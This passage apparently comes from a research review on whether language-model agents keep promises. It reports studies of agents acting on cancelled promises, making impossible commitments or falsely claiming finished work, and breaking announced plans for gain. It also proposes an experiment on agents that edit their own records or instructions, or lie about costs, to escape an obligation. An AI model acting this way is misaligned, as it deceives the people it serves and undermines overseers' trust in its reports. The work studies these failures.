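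These assistants gained nothing by accepting a false excuse, so the results show that models can be careless about excuses even without an incentive to believe them. A does have an incentive, because accepting a false excuse lets it avoid the work. Wei and colleagues gave their models a checking tool but did not instruct them to use it in these cases. An event clause should therefore specify which check A must make and what result releases A.

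### Why a written record made one mistake worse

Wei and colleagues also gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise, whom they owed it to and whether it was still open. The models saw their ledger again after every new message. The researchers left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it never acted on a cancelled promise in the main test.

The ledger nearly eliminated that mistake in four of the five models. Qwen3.5-9B went from acting on 67% of the promises that Alice or her delegate had cancelled to acting on 6%.

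But the instructions for the ledger didn't explain who could release a promise. When a colleague who had no standing to release the promise said not to book the room, the models recorded it as released in 42% to 85% of cases. They then saw this false entry after every message and followed it. Not counting promises it would have dropped anyway, Gemma wrongly dropped 11% of promises in response to such people without the ledger and 55% with it.

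The policy corrected what the models wrote down. The table shows the share of episodes that each model handled correctly.

| Model | Neither | Policy alone | Ledger alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

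GPT-6 Luna gained the most from combining the policy and the ledger because each fixed a problem that the other left. With the policy alone, it correctly identified who could cancel but acted on 49% of validly cancelled promises, up from 21% without the policy. With the ledger alone, it acted on none of them but recorded 42% of invalid cancellations as real. With both, it recorded no invalid cancellations as real. The other models' gains over the policy alone were small enough to be due to chance.

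The contents of the record also matter. When Wei and colleagues gave Gemma a note listing only the promise and the person it was owed to, Gemma acted on cancelled promises 74% of the time, up from 53%. The note still described the promise as open after it had been cancelled. Adding a line about the promise's current status reduced the figure to 32%.

A's record of its promise to B should therefore include the release condition, whether anyone has triggered it, and any evidence of that. B or C should keep a copy, because an agent trying to get out of its promise could write "released by B" in its ledger and then act on that entry. This experiment gave the models no reason to falsify their ledgers.

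The episodes were artificial in other ways. Only Alice ever answered a question, and the researchers wrote the assistant's original promise for it. Most runs had extended reasoning turned off. With it on, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma acted on far fewer cancelled promises, but without the policy they also dropped more promises on the word of people who had no right to cancel them.

### Promises that were impossible from the start

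Wei and colleagues' assistants were able to do what they had promised. Tang and colleagues studied promises that an agent's set-up makes impossible from the start, which they call empty commitments. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- **Capability:** the agent has no means of doing the act, such as promising to email a summary without access to email.
- **Temporal:** the agent won't be running when the time comes and can't schedule anything, such as promising to report when a long computation finishes.
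- **Agentive:** someone else would have to act and the agent can't arrange it, such as promising that a colleague will call back.

Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters each answered 293 requests that invite such promises. When the models had no tools and no information about their set-up, 45.9% of their replies failed. In 37.2% of replies the model made an empty commitment, mostly of the first two kinds, and in another 8.7% it falsely claimed to have already done what the user wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol usually admitted what it couldn't do, so it failed in only 4.4% of replies.

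GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the replies, including its own. Human checkers found that it graded replies as failures too readily. Even if it was wrong in every such case, the open-weight models failed at least 31.5% of the time. Researchers wrote about half of the requests. The models failed on 26.2% of the requests that came from real voice-assistant commands.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the models what they could and couldn't do reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Explicitly telling them never to promise an unscheduled action cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools, but with a scheduler it made them refuse 8.8 points more of the requests they could have fulfilled. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones cut failures by 42.5 points without tools, and raised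 refusals by only 0.8 points with a scheduler. Rewriting made the replies more honest, but it didn't make the models schedule anything.

Suppose A has no scheduler and promises to run B's job for 90 nights. If a release condition frees A when the job "becomes impossible", A might invoke it on the first night because of an obstacle that already existed when A made the promise. The condition should therefore cover only events after the promise, as the American test for impracticability does. B could also ask to see the scheduled task before paying. Even when the open-weight models had a scheduler, they didn't use it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked for more details.

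### Breaking an announced plan for gain

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their announcements when they have a reason not to. They told each model the rules of a game and the actions that it and the other players had publicly announced. The model then chose its action in private. Across six games with three to five players, nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

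Some broken promises would have harmed nobody if the other players had kept theirs. In one game, a player who volunteers for a chore gets 0. The others get 1 each if anyone volunteers, but everyone loses 5 if nobody does. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, either can back out and gain 1 while the other does the chore. The models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, compared with 38.4% when gaining would hurt the group.

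A player who promised to volunteer "unless someone else does" could stay home without breaking the promise if the other player volunteered. But if both players made this promise and each relied on the other, nobody would volunteer and each would lose 5. A release condition that depends on what other agents do needs a rule about who may use it first.

Another model, GPT-5.1, read the models' explanations for 20,428 of these departures. Most gave little or no sign that the models had noticed they were breaking a promise. This is weak evidence about what they had noticed, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

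The 56.6% figure probably overstates how often these models would break a real promise. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so no model had chosen to make one. Each game was played once, with no reputation to protect, and the rules set the model's goal as maximising its payout. A model might take a commitment it chose more seriously than an assigned one, though Shi and colleagues think that models which break an assigned commitment would probably break their own too. The models they tested are also old by now.

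### Do agents write exits, and do exits help them deal?

Agents could avoid some broken promises by writing release conditions themselves, but they rarely seem to do so. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts. In most of the simulated markets, ingredient prices varied, food spoiled and deliveries fell short. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and none of the contracts had terms for these problems. In one of the two most uncertain markets, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

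The models added such terms when the prompt suggested it, but the contracts became barely easier to keep. The terms that Sajja and colleagues could assess also differed from the exits A and B have considered. For example, a supplier might be allowed to deliver a different dish of equal value, but no clause released the supplier if ingredients became expensive.

One supplier, played by Claude Opus 5, could have used such a clause. It delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped because it would lose more money by cooking than by giving up the payments. A would face a similar choice if its remaining work cost 95, except that B has already paid.

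A way out of a promise can also prevent a deal from working. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller who can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer. This raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, and nobody else wants it. One contract lets the buyer either buy at $15,000 or get nothing. Another also lets the buyer refuse that price and offer a new one.

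Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played the buyers and sellers. The sellers adapted the product in all 288 games under the first contract and in none of the 288 under the second. A seller that had already spent $8,000 would have little choice but to accept an offer of $1,000 and lose $7,000. When Yao and colleagues separately asked buyers what they would pay for an adapted product, none offered more than $1,000 on this scale. Removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change whether the sellers adapted the product.

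People were more trusting in an earlier laboratory experiment with the same structure. Human sellers adapted the product in 90.9% of pairs under the first contract and 67.2% under the second.

B could face the sellers' problem if it had to rebuild its own systems before it could use A's output. If A could leave for free and then offer to come back at a higher price, B might not rebuild at all. An exit fee would limit how much A could demand. An event clause should be less dangerous than a general right to renegotiate, provided A can't cause or invent the event. Yao and colleagues didn't test either kind of exit, and nothing unexpected happened in their games after the parties signed.

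### Breaking a rule only for a good reason

Some evidence suggests that an agent can use an exception without becoming careless about everything else. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a simulated town with traffic rules. Before breaking a rule, an agent scored how legitimate the violation would be, considering whether obeying would cause real harm, whether a smaller violation would be enough, and whether it had a lawful alternative. If the score was below the agent's threshold, it had to obey.

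During a fire in a café, agents running on GPT-4o broke the relevant traffic rules in 81% of their decisions and unrelated rules in only 2%. They went back to obeying soon after they left the danger area. In another scenario, agents 15 minutes late for a meeting saw other pedestrians cross against a red light and copied them 4% of the time. When the researchers removed the threshold, agents copied the pedestrians 39% of the time and broke unrelated rules during the fire 21% of the time.

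This supports writing narrow exit conditions rather than relying on an agent's general judgment. But the agents hadn't promised anyone that they would stop at red lights, and they had no reason to invent a fire. They also scored their own excuses, and if A did this, it could give itself a high score whenever B's job became expensive. The experiment used older models and only five runs of each scenario, so it is a weak guide to how current agents would treat a promise that became expensive to keep.

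### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given a language-model agent a burdensome promise, a stated condition for release and the ability to rewrite itself. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes even the simpler case of such agents negotiating and carrying out their own contracts as largely unexplored. Sajja and colleagues leave renegotiation and arbitration to future work.

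The data job would make a suitable test. An agent playing A would negotiate the promise with B and put it in its own words, so that the promise was not simply assigned to it. B would pay in advance. Partway through, A would learn that the remaining work would cost it some random amount between 0 and 100. The researchers would randomly assign one of four versions of the promise:

| Version | When A may leave | What the comparison would test |
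|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Never, unless B agrees | How often A escapes without a stated exit |
| Event clause | If the work would cost more than 80 | Whether A uses the clause honestly, and whether having it reduces rewriting |
| Exit fee | If A pays B 50 | Whether A pays when rewriting would be cheaper |
| Vague clause | "If performance becomes unreasonable" | How far A stretches the wording |

A would keep its instructions, record of promises and nightly schedule in files, which it could edit in half of the runs and only read in the other half. C would check a random half of A's claims about its costs.

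The researchers would need to give A a reason to rewrite itself, because an agent that can simply stop work has none. The catering agents, for example, broke their contracts without editing anything. One solution is to have a separate program run the job each night, at A's expense, for as long as A's record shows the promise as open. A would then have to keep the promise, use its stated release condition, persuade B to release it, or change the record. A second set of runs without this program would show whether agents rewrite themselves when they could just stop. If they don't, release conditions may still be useful for reasons other than preventing rewriting.

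To distinguish deliberate rewriting from forgetting, each agent could also make a second promise, to someone else, that takes almost no effort to keep. If A deleted both records equally often, it would probably be tidying its files carelessly. If it deleted B's more often as B's job became harder, it would probably be trying to escape the promise. The second promise would also show whether an agent that rewrites itself to avoid one promise becomes less reliable about others.

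The changes should be easy to trace if A runs on a model that its provider hosts. Tallam points out that such a model keeps nothing between calls, so restoring A's original instructions and clearing A's memories gives the model exactly the same input as before. Researchers could therefore find every lasting change by comparing saved copies of A's files. They would need a separate, more expensive experiment to study agents that retrain their own weights. In another version of the experiment, A could write handover notes for a successor, and the researchers could check whether they mentioned B.

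The researchers should also vary A's instructions, telling some agents to maximise profit and giving others only an ordinary description of the job. Otherwise, the experiment might measure obedience to the prompt. They should also use many different jobs, since a single faulty task noticeably changed Wei and colleagues' results.

The main measure should be how much B receives, including any fees, rather than how often A rewrites itself, because A might stop rewriting itself and lie about its costs instead. The stated exit would pass the test if, compared with the rigid promise, A rewrote itself less often and B received at least as much.

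The number of runs needed depends on how common rewriting is. In the earlier model of A's choices, the event clause halved rewriting from 40% to 20%. With about 80 independent runs of each version, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the real rates were 4% and 2%, they would need about 1,100 runs of each for the same chance.
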